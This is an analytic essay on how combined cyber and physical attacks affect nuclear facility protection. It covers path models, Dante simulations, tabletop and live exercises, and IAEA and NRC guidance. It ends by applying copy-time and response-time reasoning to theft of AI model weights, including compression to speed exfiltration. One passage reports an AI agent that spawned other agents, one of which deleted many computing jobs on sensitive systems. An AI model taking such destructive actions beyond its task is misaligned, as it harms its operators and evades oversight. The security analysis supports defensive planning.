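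An analyst can test every combination of four systems, but the number of combinations grows quickly as systems are added. Hahn (2026), in *Analytic Solutions to Determining Cyber Threat Risk*, calculates that there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 items from 100. That work concerns attacks on reactor controls, but an alarm system with hundreds of devices poses the same problem. According to Snell and Rivers, NRC inspectors have found as many as 2,500 important digital devices at a single site.

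One remedy is to start with functions, because a site has far fewer functions than devices. Snell and Rivers first use the physical model to find protections whose loss would push the site below its required rating, then ask computer specialists whether a cyberattack could cause that loss. At the pump site, the specialists would examine the outer-door sensor before the inner-door sensor, because the inner-door alarm already comes too late. This order saves work, but the analyst still has to test together any protections that share a computer.

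The analyst should use a map of the network to determine what the hacker can and can't do, because assuming an all-powerful hacker would be as useless as assuming a "super-insider". A hacker who controls the alarm server can silence the sensors connected to it, but can't remove a concrete wall or stop a person nearby from hearing somebody break through it.

Suppose the pump site's fence and both doors have electronic sensors connected to one server, while detection at the wall depends on somebody hearing the attackers and calling the guards on a separate telephone. The table shows what remains of each earlier design if an undetected hack disables the server.

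| Design | P_I with everything working | P_I with the server disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | 0.640 | 0 |
| Response cut to 40 seconds | 0.892 | 0.700 |
| Pump delay raised to 50 seconds | 0.892 | 0.700 |
| Outer-door detection raised to 0.9 | 0.910 | 0 |
| All three | 0.997 | 0.700 |

In the original design, the call from the wall comes 16 seconds too late. It would come in time if the guards responded faster or the adversary's task at the pump took longer. The better door sensor does not help, because it depends on the same server as the sensor it replaced.

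## What have studies and exercises of combined attacks found?

Nearly all published studies of combined attacks use a fictional facility and assume that the cyberattack succeeds. The simplest is a Brazilian study by Tavares and colleagues, whose treatment of false video is described in the previous section. It applies EASI and a multipath search to a research reactor at a fictional institute. Five attackers, with an insider who has computer skills, try to sabotage the reactor and can choose among 36 paths. Ten armed guards need 150 seconds to respond.

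With everything working, system effectiveness on the weakest path is 0.90. The false video cuts detection at the double fence from 0.8 to 0.02, which lowers effectiveness to 0.54. The loss of a single digital system therefore raises the attackers' chance of success from 10% to 46%.

The remaining 0.54 comes almost entirely from people. With a 150-second response, the critical detection point is at the double fence. The published figures imply that the watchtowers and patrols near the outer fence, which the hack doesn't affect, have about a 0.54 chance of noticing the attackers.

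The size of the drop depends on the assumed detection probability of 0.02 at the fence. The hack doesn't affect the double fence's infrared sensors, so a value this low makes sense only if operators trust an empty picture over nearly every alarm. If detection at the fence fell by half instead, to 0.4, effectiveness would be about 0.72. The study also uses the P_N for 12 guards, 0.99, although the site has 10. This probably matters much less.

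Tavares and colleagues conclude that losing the cameras is worse than having a weakened emergency door, which gave an effectiveness of 0.64 in an earlier study. That ranking would be more convincing if they had tested both in the same model.

### 9,600 simulated battles

Sandia's Dante program, unlike EASI, simulates individual attackers and guards who see, hear, move and shoot. Maccarone and colleagues used it for the simulated small modular reactor site described earlier. Six attackers try to break into the reactor's containment. Of the twelve armed officers, four are in armored towers, two are in a patrol car and six patrol inside the reactor building.

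The cyberattack can disable four detection systems: the fence sensors, the building cameras, the door sensors and the motion detectors. The fence system includes the cameras on the towers. The table shows seven of the 16 combinations, each with 600 battles.

| Detection systems still working | Battles the defenders won |
|---|---|
| All four | 97.8% |
| Building cameras only | 99.8% |
| Fence system only | 98.8% |
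| Door sensors and motion detectors | 65.2% |
| Door sensors only | 64.8% |
| Motion detectors only | 16.8% |
| None | 16.2% |

With 600 runs, random error is roughly one percentage point for results near 98% and four for results near 65%. The differences among the top three rows therefore mean little, but the drops below them result from the model rather than random error.

The defenders need only the building cameras or the fence system to win nearly all battles. They win 97.7% without the cameras, 97.2% without the fence system, and 65.2% with neither. Testing one loss at a time would have missed this drop, as with the open door and the slower guards at the pump site.

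The guards' orders probably explain much of the pattern. A camera lets the alarm station confirm an attack, and the commander then sends guards to prepared defensive positions. A motion detector can't confirm an attack, so the commander only sends someone to look. Door sensors also trigger the move to defensive positions, but by then the attackers have reached the building.

The researchers were surprised that the defenders' win rate rose from 97.8% to 99.5% when only the door sensors were disabled. Maccarone and colleagues suggest that door alarms made the guards rush toward the attackers and expose themselves. If so, the site should keep the sensors and change the guards' orders. But the increase may also be due to chance, because the analysis tested 15 effects, and even if none were real, at least one would look this strong about a quarter of the time.

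### From battles to a network design

Maccarone and colleagues used these results to design a network that puts the building cameras and the fence system in separate, strictly protected security zones. The door sensors and motion detectors share a third, less strictly protected zone, because losing both together did no harm while the other systems worked.

Their reason for separating the cameras from the fence system is strong, because the extra damage from losing both is far too large to be chance. Their reason for giving each stricter protection is weaker. They cite the defenders' slightly worse results when either one was missing, but those differences were well within random error. A better reason for stricter protection is that each system backs up the other.

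By a rough calculation, separating the four systems into three zones could cut the attackers' chance of winning from about 19% to 4% without adding a sensor or guard. The calculation assumes that attackers have a 0.2 chance of compromising any one zone, independent of the others. If all four systems are on one network, the defenders win 0.8 × 97.8% + 0.2 × 16.2%, or about 81% of battles. With the three zones, they win about 96%.

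Another site might need different zones. The simulated attackers follow the same plan whichever sensors are down, so the motion detectors might be more useful against a team that took another route. Locks and radios also keep working throughout the study. Maccarone and colleagues warn against taking design recommendations directly from this example and say each facility needs its own analysis.

### Three reactor designs on a tabletop

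*Cyber-Physical Attack* (Hahn, 2026) describes a set of tabletop exercises in which specialists in computer and physical security played out attacks on three reactor designs. Each attack began with a hack, which the players represented only by its effects on the protection system. The cameras might stop detecting intruders, the badge-controlled locks might stop delaying them, or the perimeter sensors might fail. The players tried these losses one at a time and in every combination.

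Each site faced five attackers, plus a separate hacker and an insider who supplied door codes. The guard forces differed from site to site. The table leaves out staff in the alarm station.

| Design | Armed officers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Integral pressurized-water reactor | 7 | Defenders won whatever the hack disabled |
| Microreactor | 3 | Attackers could win, possibly even without a hack |
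| Small modular reactor | 12 | Attackers won in most cases where two or more functions were lost |

The hack made the clearest difference at the small modular reactor, the site with the most guards. The defenders won when any one of three functions was lost, but in two of those three cases the attackers had already reached their target. When two functions were lost, the attackers won in two of the three combinations, and they also won when all three were lost. In path-model terms, the site had come to depend on neutralization because interruption came so late.

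The defense of the pressurized-water reactor succeeded even when the players assumed that the attackers had entered the building unseen. Hahn explains that the attackers needed about 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) to complete their tasks, and that the guards were already in blast-resistant positions overlooking the inside of the building. The guards could fire from there through gun ports, so the attackers had to defeat the whole guard force before they could carry out the sabotage. Hahn still recommends strengthening one stairwell, so the exercise did not show that the design could defeat every attack.

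The microreactor's three officers could lose if a distraction drew staff out of the alarm station. Whether the attackers also needed a hack depended on the local rules for using force, though a hack improved their chances. The attackers lost when the players added what the industry calls shark cages, enclosures of heavy steel grating that attackers have to get through before they reach a door. The site still relied heavily on long task times and on how soon outside help could arrive.

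In the introduction, Hahn calls the small modular reactor "inherently defensive" and says that the pressurized-water reactor follows conventional principles. The results suggest the reverse, and Hahn later says that the small modular reactor resembles more conventional designs. How each building affected the attackers matters more than these labels.

### Delay and guards that don't depend on a computer

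Attackers at the pressurized-water reactor had 83 minutes of work ahead of them, so they could pass every sensor and still be far from finished when somebody heard them. This moves the critical detection point deep into the building, where people can detect the attackers by their noise.

An earlier tabletop exercise supports this. In *Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities*, Evans, Sweet and colleagues (2025) tested a hypothetical site with three reactors, guards in four armored towers and a cage on every door into the reactor buildings. The attacking teams had four to eight members. In four scenarios, a hack disabled or falsified cameras and other early-warning equipment, and in some it also defeated badge-controlled locks. The defenders won all four, usually after the attackers revealed themselves by opening fire.

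Evans and colleagues credit the cages and the towers' overlapping fields of fire. In one scenario, the hack opened a cage's lock, but the attackers still had to break through the building door behind it, and the guards defeated them there. The cage's electronic lock depends on a computer, unlike its grating, so Evans and colleagues recommend adding a physical lock in case a hacker compromises the electronic one.

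In the hardest scenario, the attackers had an armed drone and help from a guard, which went beyond the threat the site was designed to defeat. The outcome was close, as a guard stopped the last attacker inside a reactor building after the site had lost six armed staff and two towers.

Hahn found, however, that towers gave the small modular reactor no significant advantage once its perimeter sensors were down. The guards in the 2025 exercise had planned to watch the doors of the reactor buildings first and the perimeter second, so they were looking at the place where the attackers had to stop and work. That may explain why the results differed, although the two sites also had different layouts.

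Having guards near the target isn't enough either. The Dante site had six officers inside the reactor building, and the defenders still lost five battles in six when all the detection systems were down. The officers were patrolling different floors and moved to their defensive positions only on orders, which depended on alarms and reports. At the pressurized-water reactor, the guards were already behind armor in the right place. The sites and methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the logic of timely detection, because guards who are already in position have almost no response time for a hacker to lengthen.

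Moosir (2024), in *Cyber-Physical Blended Attacks*, by contrast examined a microreactor site whose delay and response partly depended on computers. Losing the perimeter sensors or biometric door readers had minimal impact, losing the cameras had a moderate impact, and losing the hydraulic vehicle barriers or remotely operated weapons had a severe impact. This is consistent with the Dante results, because Maccarone and colleagues disabled only detection. A remotely operated weapon may replace several guards, so a hack that disables it has the same effect as removing all of them at once.

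### Does anyone notice the hack?

The simulated guards in Dante never suspect false sensor data, but real staff might. In May 2023, Sandia and Canadian Nuclear Laboratories held a live exercise at a mock nuclear site in New Mexico to see how people would react. In *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise*, Erdman, Rowland and colleagues (2023) say they believe it was the first force-on-force exercise to fully integrate a cyberattack. Staff from the Canadian operator Bruce Power, who had not seen the scenario, ran the alarm station and the cybersecurity desk. Sandia guards played both the intruders and the responders, according to Sandia Lab News (2023).

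The physical security staff realized something was wrong about 75 minutes before the cybersecurity staff did. They locked down the entrance, checked that everyone on site was accounted for and asked for more patrols. The intruders later got through the outer and inner doors, but the guards stopped them before they entered the target room.

The cybersecurity staff were slower partly because they had a higher standard of proof. Erdman and colleagues suggest that an alert may also have seemed minor because it reported an unusual login without explaining what the account controlled. The physical security staff were willing to act on incomplete information, but extra patrols are expensive to keep up for days, and staff who react to every oddity may eventually stop reacting, as happened at Y-12.

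The exercise is weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders would win. It followed one script, in which nothing the defenders did could change the attackers' behavior, and it compressed the whole attack into a working day. Erdman and colleagues call the results anecdotal. Maccarone and colleagues later cited the same exercise as showing that defenders "struggled to cope" and that nuclear facilities are not prepared. Erdman and colleagues judged the guards more favorably than the cybersecurity team, which ran out of time to interpret what it was seeing.

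Evans and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running one of their scenarios twice. In the first run, nobody was monitoring the security network, and the site lost a guard and a tower before the guards defeated the attackers. In the second, cybersecurity staff noticed the intrusion and warned the guards, who kept the use of their cameras and stopped the attackers just inside the outer fence without losing anyone. Evans and colleagues report that few plants, if any, monitor their security networks this way. Participants in the 2023 exercise noted that guards work around the clock while cybersecurity staff work weekday business hours, so an attack at night might look more like the first run.

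The IAEA describes a Slovenian exercise that combined insiders, outside hackers and physical intrusions at a hypothetical facility. In December 2025, Slovenia's nuclear regulator held another cybersecurity exercise with the Krško power plant. According to GOV.SI's *KiVA2025* (2025), the two earlier exercises helped test and improve procedures. South Korean facilities hold physical protection exercises and cybersecurity exercises, and Kim (2022) argues in *The Necessity of Exercise for Nuclear Facilities Considering a Blended Attack* for exercises that consider both kinds of attack together.

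### How much weight can the results bear?

The percentages from different studies measure different things and shouldn't be ranked against each other. The Brazilian 0.54 is a calculated effectiveness for the weakest of 36 paths, while Dante's 65.2% is the share of battles won against one fixed plan. A tabletop win is a single outcome, not a probability. In the exercise by Evans and colleagues, a program simulated each gunfight 100 times, and a person who was neutralized in at least 60 of the runs counted as neutralized from then on. This rule can overstate either side's chances. If a defender win depends on three such fights in a row, and the defenders have a 0.6 chance of winning each, the tabletop records a victory that would happen about 22% of the time.

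Expert judgment affects the tabletop results in other ways. Evans and colleagues gave each side about an hour to plan, and acknowledge that attackers with more time to study the site might have done better. In one scenario, the attacking team conceded before its last members were beaten. The researchers also barred the hackers from using previously unknown software flaws, which would make the hack easier to resist than one by a more capable group.

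Most of the studies assume that the hack succeeds, so they measure how much damage it would do but not how likely it is to succeed. The assumption is plausible. Maccarone and colleagues report that a team of three developed working attacks for the 2023 exercise in less than a week, though an insider had to give them a way in. *Potential Weaknesses in the Cyber Systems of High-Security Physical Protection Systems* (Clem, Atkins and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier Sandia research, which found that cyberattacks could have devastating effects on a testbed but did not establish that working sites were vulnerable to the same attacks.

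There has also been little independent checking. Hahn worked on the live exercise, the Dante study and both sets of tabletop exercises, and Moosir is at Sandia too. Agreement among these studies is partly agreement among colleagues who share tools and ideas about how guards behave. Sandia's *Physical & Cyber Security Modeling Interfacing Through Dante and ARCADE* acknowledges that little research has characterized this kind of threat. The Brazilian study is from outside the group, but it takes its detection and delay values from a standard textbook by a Sandia author and tests only one loss.

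The best-supported finding is that a site should test losses together. This follows from how backups work and appears in both the Dante battles and the small modular reactor's tabletop results. The case for long physical delay and guards already in position is also good, but it relies more heavily on one successful design. A second team could test that case by moving the Dante site's six indoor officers into fortified positions before the attack begins, leaving every sensor disabled, and measuring how far the defenders' 16.2% rises.

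## What does international guidance ask of facilities facing combined attacks?

The exercises suggest that a site should test what happens when it loses its digital and physical protections together, but many operators will do this only if a regulator requires it. Regulators often base their requirements on IAEA guidance, which calls for considering combined attacks but includes much less on how to calculate their effects.

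### When the guidance is binding

Nuclear security is each state's responsibility, so IAEA guidance is not binding. When the IAEA writes that a state "should" do something, it means there is international agreement that the measure, or an equivalent, is necessary.

A recommendation becomes an obligation when a state writes it into law or accepts it in an agreement. This has happened most often with INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, which date from 1975 and are now in their fifth revision, published in 2011. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, reports that some national regulations and many bilateral agreements refer to INFCIRC/225. Many regulators, particularly in countries with advanced nuclear programs, say they follow its spirit but not every word.

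IAEA security publications come in four tiers. Fundamentals set out the aims of a state's nuclear security, and recommendations, such as INFCIRC/225, describe the measures it should take. Implementing guides (marked G in their publication numbers) explain how a state could carry out those measures, and technical guidance (marked T) gives details on particular subjects. States tend to treat INFCIRC/225 as more authoritative than the guides below it, but most of the advice on combined attacks is in those guides.

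### One paragraph and four guides

All of that advice is based on paragraph 4.10 of INFCIRC/225, under which computers used for physical protection, nuclear safety and material accounting "should be protected against compromise (e.g. cyber attack, manipulation or falsification)", to a standard that fits the state's threat assessment or design basis threat. Paragraph 4.10 is in the chapter on theft, and paragraph 5.19 covers the same subject for sabotage. According to Lackner, the term "cyber attack" appears nowhere else in the document, including the chapter on transport.

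An operator could comply with paragraph 4.10 by protecting each computer separately, without working out whether the guards would still arrive in time if that protection failed, or if an insider had also left a door open.

The IAEA's implementing guide 42-G, *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (2021), goes further, advising that risk assessments consider all aspects of security together, because a blended attack may combine them, and that assessors be able to consult specialists in each. It also advises states to hold exercises that include blended attacks and to check that they have enough people to respond, since an attack may require guards and computer specialists from different organizations at the same time.

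Some states write one design basis threat for physical attacks and another for cyberattacks. An annex to 42-G recommends developing the two together, because otherwise a site might be able to defeat each threat separately without anyone having considered an attacker who uses both. Experts from more than 20 states wrote this text because the existing recommendations had too little on computer security. But the IAEA doesn't treat annexes as an integral part of its guides, so states can choose whether to give this one the status of a recommendation.

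The IAEA's technical guide 33-T, *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, covers the systems that measure and control a plant's equipment. The IAEA warns that an attack on these systems could contribute to sabotage or help a thief remove nuclear material.

The main guide on insiders is 8-G (Rev. 1), published in 2020, the source of the earlier example of a manager who sends material away with a counterfeit order. It divides defenses into preventive measures, which reduce the number of potential insiders and their opportunities, and protective measures, which detect, delay and respond to insiders' actions.

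The IAEA's technical guide *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (17-T, Rev. 1) refers readers to 8-G and applies its ideas to computers. It includes unwitting insiders, whom an attacker has tricked into helping. A background check is unlikely to identify them because they have no malicious motive. In a path model, their help has the same effect as deliberate help.

The IAEA also notes that an insider may collect login details over weeks, months or years. This supports treating the preparation phase separately, as Snell and Rivers do.

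### Applying the method to an alarm station

17-T gives the most detailed method for protecting computers. The operator identifies the functions the site must perform, decides how much protection each one needs, and then decides which computers to group together. The method matters for an alarm station, for example, because nearly every alarm on an adversary path passes through it.

The operator first lists the site's functions, without considering what equipment performs them. At an alarm station, for example, these include receiving alarms, checking them on video, controlling doors and directing guards. The IAEA gives detecting and assessing an intrusion "at a critical detection point" as an example of a security function. The path model identifies that point, so the computer specialists need its results before they can finish the list.

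Facilities need more than the baseline result because insider help can move the critical detection point. At the pump site, the outer-door sensor normally matters most, but if the inner door is open and the guards are slowed, only the fence sensor still gives the guards enough time to respond. An operator who had strongly protected only the outer-door sensor would then depend on a fence sensor without strong protection.

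Next, the operator judges how much harm would follow if each function went wrong. The IAEA recommends assessing each function twice, once by itself and once with the functions that depend on it, and using the higher result. For example, a power supply that seems minor by itself may get a higher rating because the alarm display depends on it.

The operator then gives each function a security level based on how much protection it needs. The IAEA's example for a power plant has five levels, with level 1 the strictest. Level 1 is for systems whose compromise could expose people outside the plant to radiation. Level 2 includes systems whose compromise could weaken the plant's physical protection. The table applies these examples to an alarm station.

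| Function | Values it supports in the path model | Level in the IAEA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and displaying alarms | P_D for every connected sensor | 2 |
| Checking alarms on video | P_D, sometimes response time | 2 |
| Controlling doors | Delay and P_D at those doors | 2 |
| Directing the site's guards | Response time, sometimes P_N | 2 |
| Telephoning outside forces | Response time and number of responders | 4 |
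| Office email | None | 5 |

At level 2, the station's computers may send data to a level 3 network but may receive almost nothing from it. Nobody may maintain them remotely. Few people have access, and the site keeps ordinary users separate from administrators. Level 1 allows no incoming network data, with rare exceptions, and requires a two-person rule.

An operator could reasonably argue that the alarm station belongs in level 1, because intruders who enter while its alarms are silenced could cause the same release that puts a reactor's safety system in level 1. The example seems to put physical protection in level 2 because silencing the alarms does not by itself release any radiation. The IAEA leaves room for the operator's argument by accepting that a system with no safety role may need strict protection if it is critical to preventing a severe security event. The choice of level matters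 most for insiders, because a lone administrator could legitimately change the alarm system at level 2 but not at level 1.

The telephone's security level is harder to justify. The IAEA lists the telephone among the systems in a plant's main control room and puts it in level 4, apparently because it needs outside lines, which the stricter levels mostly exclude. But a site that depends on the police to defeat its attackers also depends on being able to call them, so it would need a second way to call for help that doesn't share equipment with the first.

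### From levels to zones

A security level determines how strongly to protect a system. A security zone is a group of computers at the same level with a common boundary, and the site controls the data that crosses that boundary. A site can have several zones at one level. The IAEA suggests separate zones for systems that perform different functions, for backups of the same function, and for systems that different departments manage.

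Computers in the same zone communicate as trusted systems. The IAEA acknowledges that no security measure can effectively monitor or protect this internal traffic, so an analyst should assume that a hacker who controls one computer in a zone may control them all. The zone map therefore helps path analysis by showing which values a single compromise might change together.

Suppose a hacker could use one of the pump site's computers to open the inner door and another to slow the guards by 30 seconds. As with insider help, P_I falls from 0.64 to 0.10 only if the hacker does both. If the two computers share a zone that has a 0.2 chance of being compromised, P_I averages 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.532. If they are in separate zones, each with an independent 0.2 chance of compromise, the chance of losing both is only 0.04, and P_I averages 0.618. Separating the computers recovers most of the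 lost protection without making either one harder to attack. Sandia's network design study used simulated battles to make the same kind of choice.

Separate zones can also limit how far an attacker gets by using a previously unknown software flaw. Herdes, White and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Computer Security Architectures for Facilities with Radioactive Materials*, give this as a reason to divide the networks of physical protection systems into zones. They report that many nuclear power plants already have such designs.

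The method is hard to apply to alarm systems. Ideally, each system would perform one function, but the IAEA notes that separate products aren't always available for physical protection, so one system may handle several. If a single product manages the alarms, cameras and doors, the operator can't put them in different zones. Sensors add to the difficulty because they are spread across the whole site, and some are outside its fences. In the IAEA's example, level 2 equipment sits in the plant's most protected rooms, and the site armors any network cables that run through less secure areas.

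### Binding rules in the United States

Section 73.54 of the federal regulations, which the NRC adopted in 2009, requires US nuclear power plants to protect the computers and networks they use for safety, security and emergency preparedness, including their alarm computers. It also covers support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. Plants must provide high assurance that they can protect these systems against cyberattacks, up to and including the one in the design basis threat. They must also make their cybersecurity programs part of their physical protection programs, a step that isn't in paragraph 4.10.

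The rule itself does not include the five levels, but the NRC describes a similar arrangement in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which explains one acceptable way to comply. The guide numbers the levels in the opposite direction, with 4 as the strictest, and its example puts security computers at level 4 alongside safety computers. This placement matches the view of the operator who wanted the alarm station in the IAEA's level 1.

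Section 73.55, on physical protection, requires each plant to have an insider mitigation program that draws on its programs for unescorted access, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and physical protection. It is one of the few binding rules that explicitly connect insiders, computers and guards.

The same section requires each plant to have two alarm stations, and no single act within the design basis threat may disable both. An operator in one station must not be able to switch off a sensor, or a lock on a door to a protected or vital area, without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other. This works like a two-person rule with the people in different rooms, so one dishonest operator can't secretly open a path.

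A shared server could weaken that arrangement, because a hacker who controlled it might be able to deceive both operators. The design basis threat includes a cyberattack, so the NRC could plausibly treat the compromise of that server as a single act that disables both stations. If it did, the stations would need separate computers as well as separate rooms.

Section 73.55 also requires plants to consider cyberattacks when they identify target sets, the combinations of equipment that a saboteur would have to disable. A hacker who disables part of a target set leaves the intruders with less to do, which a model of sensors and doors might miss. Suppose the pump site had a second pump, and the intruders had to spend another 110 seconds reaching and destroying it. The guards could then respond in time to an alarm at the inner door, and P_I would be 0.989. If a hacker shut down the second pump,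 the intruders would need to destroy only the first, and P_I would fall back to 0.64 even with every sensor and lock still working.

Section 73.55 also requires ten armed responders. The NRC proposed removing that requirement in June 2026, so parts of the section may change.

### Does the guidance explain how to combine the effects?

In its guide 17-T, the IAEA advises operators to consider attacks that involve insiders, several networks, and cyber and physical actions at once. It also recommends that operators not use identical scenarios to set their requirements and to check them, so that defences are not tested only against the attacks they were designed to stop. The suggested methods include tabletop exercises, computer simulations and force-on-force exercises.

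The guides do not explain how to turn the results into a P_I. Computer security assessments usually give ratings such as high, medium or low, and the IAEA noted in 2021 that there was no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risk. An analyst may therefore know that the alarm station's protection is rated "high" but have no value for P_EC, the chance that the computer defenses hold. Two of the example attack scenarios in 17-T end when the attacker has enough information to plan an attack on the site or its protection system, and do not consider whether the guards would arrive in time.

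One passage in the IAEA's guidance comes close to giving a value, but it is ambiguous. The IAEA advises operators to justify their assumptions about "the likelihood of attacks or their success", and to set the likelihood at 1 for scenarios that could lead to theft or an unacceptable release of radiation. If this means that an attack is certain, it adds nothing to a path model, because P_I already assumes an attack. If it means that the cyberattack is certain to succeed, P_EC is zero. At the pump site, with a network that has a 0.7 chance of keeping hackers out, P_I is 0.478 on the first reading and 0.10 on the second.

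The second reading is more useful for designing the physical defenses because it shows what would remain if the network failed. It is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on the network, since better computer security could never improve the result. An analyst could calculate both figures and use each for the decision it suits. But the methods for doing this come from researchers such as Gordon and Wyss, and a regulator who wanted comparable results from different sites would have to choose one.

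The lack of an official formula has some advantages, because P_EC is so hard to measure that a formula approved by the IAEA could make a guess look like a finding. But the IAEA could close part of the gap by advising operators to give path analysts the zone map and to recalculate P_I with each zone lost, both alone and together with credible insider help. This would require only the physical model and a list of what each zone controls, with no new probabilities.

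### The revision under way

The IAEA is revising its recommendations. It began a review in 2019, and in 2024 member states agreed to revise INFCIRC/225 and the three other top-level publications. Lackner reports that expert meetings started in early 2025 and that more had followed by August. The plans include better coverage of computer security, insiders and new technologies, but repeatedly describe the changes as limited.

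Lackner proposes mentioning computer security throughout the text because she thinks a separate chapter might make it look optional. Her version of paragraph 4.10 would cover all digital systems used in a facility, and any others that can access sensitive data about it, instead of only those for physical protection, safety and accounting. She also suggests that designers consider cybersecurity across the whole facility, including networked devices. These changes would bring more computers under the recommendation but would not give analysts a method for calculating the effect of losing several at once.

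Other specialists, including Matthew Bunn, have called for a more extensive revision. Lackner favors a modest one because all member states must agree to it and then need time to adopt it. That is a good reason to keep formulas out of a document that should last at least ten years, but an instruction to evaluate cyber, insider and physical effects together would be short and unlikely to go out of date.

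The new text won't apply everywhere as soon as the IAEA publishes it. Some agreements commit states to follow all future revisions of INFCIRC/225, while others name a particular revision. A state whose agreement names the fifth revision could keep the 2011 wording of paragraph 4.10 until it renegotiates the agreement or changes its own rules.

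## Does a detection, delay and response timeline fit the theft of AI model weights?

Nuclear guidance deals mostly with physical targets, such as uranium or a reactor's pumps. In an AI data center, one of the most valuable targets is the computer file that holds a model's weights, and a thief in another country can copy it without passing a guard. But the file is so large that copying it takes time, and its owner may be able to cut the connection before the copy is complete. An analyst can compare the time needed to copy the file with the time the owner needs to detect the theft and cut the connection, as in a nuclear path model.

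### Why weights are worth stealing

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model. RAND, a US research organization, calls weights an AI developer's "crown jewels". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing the weights of a leading model, and says that thieves could easily use them.

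The developer also loses control over how people use a stolen model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens both requests and their answers for help with biological weapons, but a thief could run a stolen copy without the screening software. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centers, adds in her talk *Security* (2025) that thieves can remove the safety training from the model itself.

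The incentive to steal weights may be growing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, says that Anthropic is checking customers more strictly and making it harder for rivals to train their own models on Claude's answers. As these routes become harder, theft becomes more attractive by comparison.

Model weights differ from an AI company's other secrets in their size. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and it is hard to send that much data out unnoticed. Size does not protect the ideas behind a model. Thiergart notes that a valuable secret may be a few lines of code, and RAND warns that such ideas can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A timeline based on copying time is therefore useful for weights but not for ideas.

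### Copying time as delay

A thief who attacks over the network has to get in, gain enough access and reach the weights before copying anything. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides possible attacks into similar stages. In a path model, these stages correspond to the fences and doors, and an alarm at any of them lets the defenders start responding before the copying begins. Copying corresponds to the last task, like destroying the pump in the earlier example.

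The delay is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. The response time runs from the first alarm until somebody cuts the connection. No guards have to travel across a site, so most of this time goes into deciding whether the alarm is real. An automatic system could respond in seconds, but it might disconnect paying customers by mistake, so a company may want a person to check first.

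To make the arithmetic easy to follow, suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the response takes an hour.

| Connection speed | Time to copy everything | Critical detection point | Share copied by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Before copying starts | None |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 73 minutes after the start | 55% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 21 hours after the start | 95.5% |
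| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 9.2 days after the start | 99.6% |

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds. Because the response takes 3,600 seconds, the alarm has to come within the first 4,400 seconds, or 73 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, copying takes 800 seconds, and only an alarm from an earlier stage could give the defenders enough time to respond.

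A slower connection also gives the defenders more chances to notice the theft. Suppose they check outgoing traffic once an hour, and each check independently has a 0.02 chance of revealing the copying. At 1 gigabit per second, only one check comes early enough, so P_I is 0.02. At 10 megabits per second, 221 do, so P_I is 0.99.

That 0.99 is probably too optimistic. If the first check misses the copying because the traffic looks normal, the next 220 may miss it for the same reason. Under the formula for highly dependent checks that Durán and Wyss applied to nuclear accounting, P_I would be about 0.04. Slow copying resembles protracted theft in that repeated checks may fail together and the speed of the response hardly matters. Cutting the response time from an hour to a minute would add less than 1% to the time available for detection.

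### How big is the file?

The exact sizes of the leading closed models are not public. IAPS describes their weights as terabyte-scale, and a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) does take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. They chose that figure to represent GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it may not describe a current one. Copying 3.6 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second would take 8 hours.

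A thief may not need the whole file, however. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. Thieves can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later by retraining the model on their own computers. Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and report sixteenfold compression, after which the model's score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

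In the earlier example, sixteenfold compression would cut the copying time at 1 gigabit per second from 2.2 hours to 8 minutes, so no alarm during the copying could come early enough for responders to stop it. At 10 megabits per second, it would cut the time from nine days to 14 hours.

There is little evidence that a leading model can be compressed this much. When Brown and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by more than a hundredfold, but for the largest one they measured only how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, not how well the model worked. An analyst should still calculate the delay for a compressed file, because a developer that relies on the full size may have much less time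 than it thinks.

Compressing the weights may also give the developer another chance to detect the theft, because the thief has to compress them on the developer's own servers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this activity might be noticeable and that their calculations leave it out.

### Nothing is missing, and nothing comes back

Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory like the one that revealed the uranium theft in Wilmington would show nothing missing. Defenders have to notice the copying itself, from access records or outgoing traffic.

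The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not monitoring that employee's use of AI. The agent started several others, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, a sign that copying would not have left.

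Recovering stolen weights is also less certain than recovering stolen uranium. The FBI could arrest the Wilmington thief and return the uranium, and the plant could weigh it to confirm that it was all there. But police who seize a stolen copy of a model can't know whether the thief has made another. Defenders therefore have to act before the copy is complete to have any confidence of stopping the theft.

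Interrupting the theft of model weights may only delay it, because the thief keeps whatever has already been copied, whereas a nuclear thief whom guards stop at the gate has to start again with nothing. In the example at 1 gigabit per second, suppose an alarm sounds after 20 minutes and the defenders cut the connection an hour later. By then the thief has 60% of the file. If the thief gets back in the next month, copying the other 40% will take 53 minutes. That is less than the hour the defenders need to respond, so even an immediate alarm would come too late.

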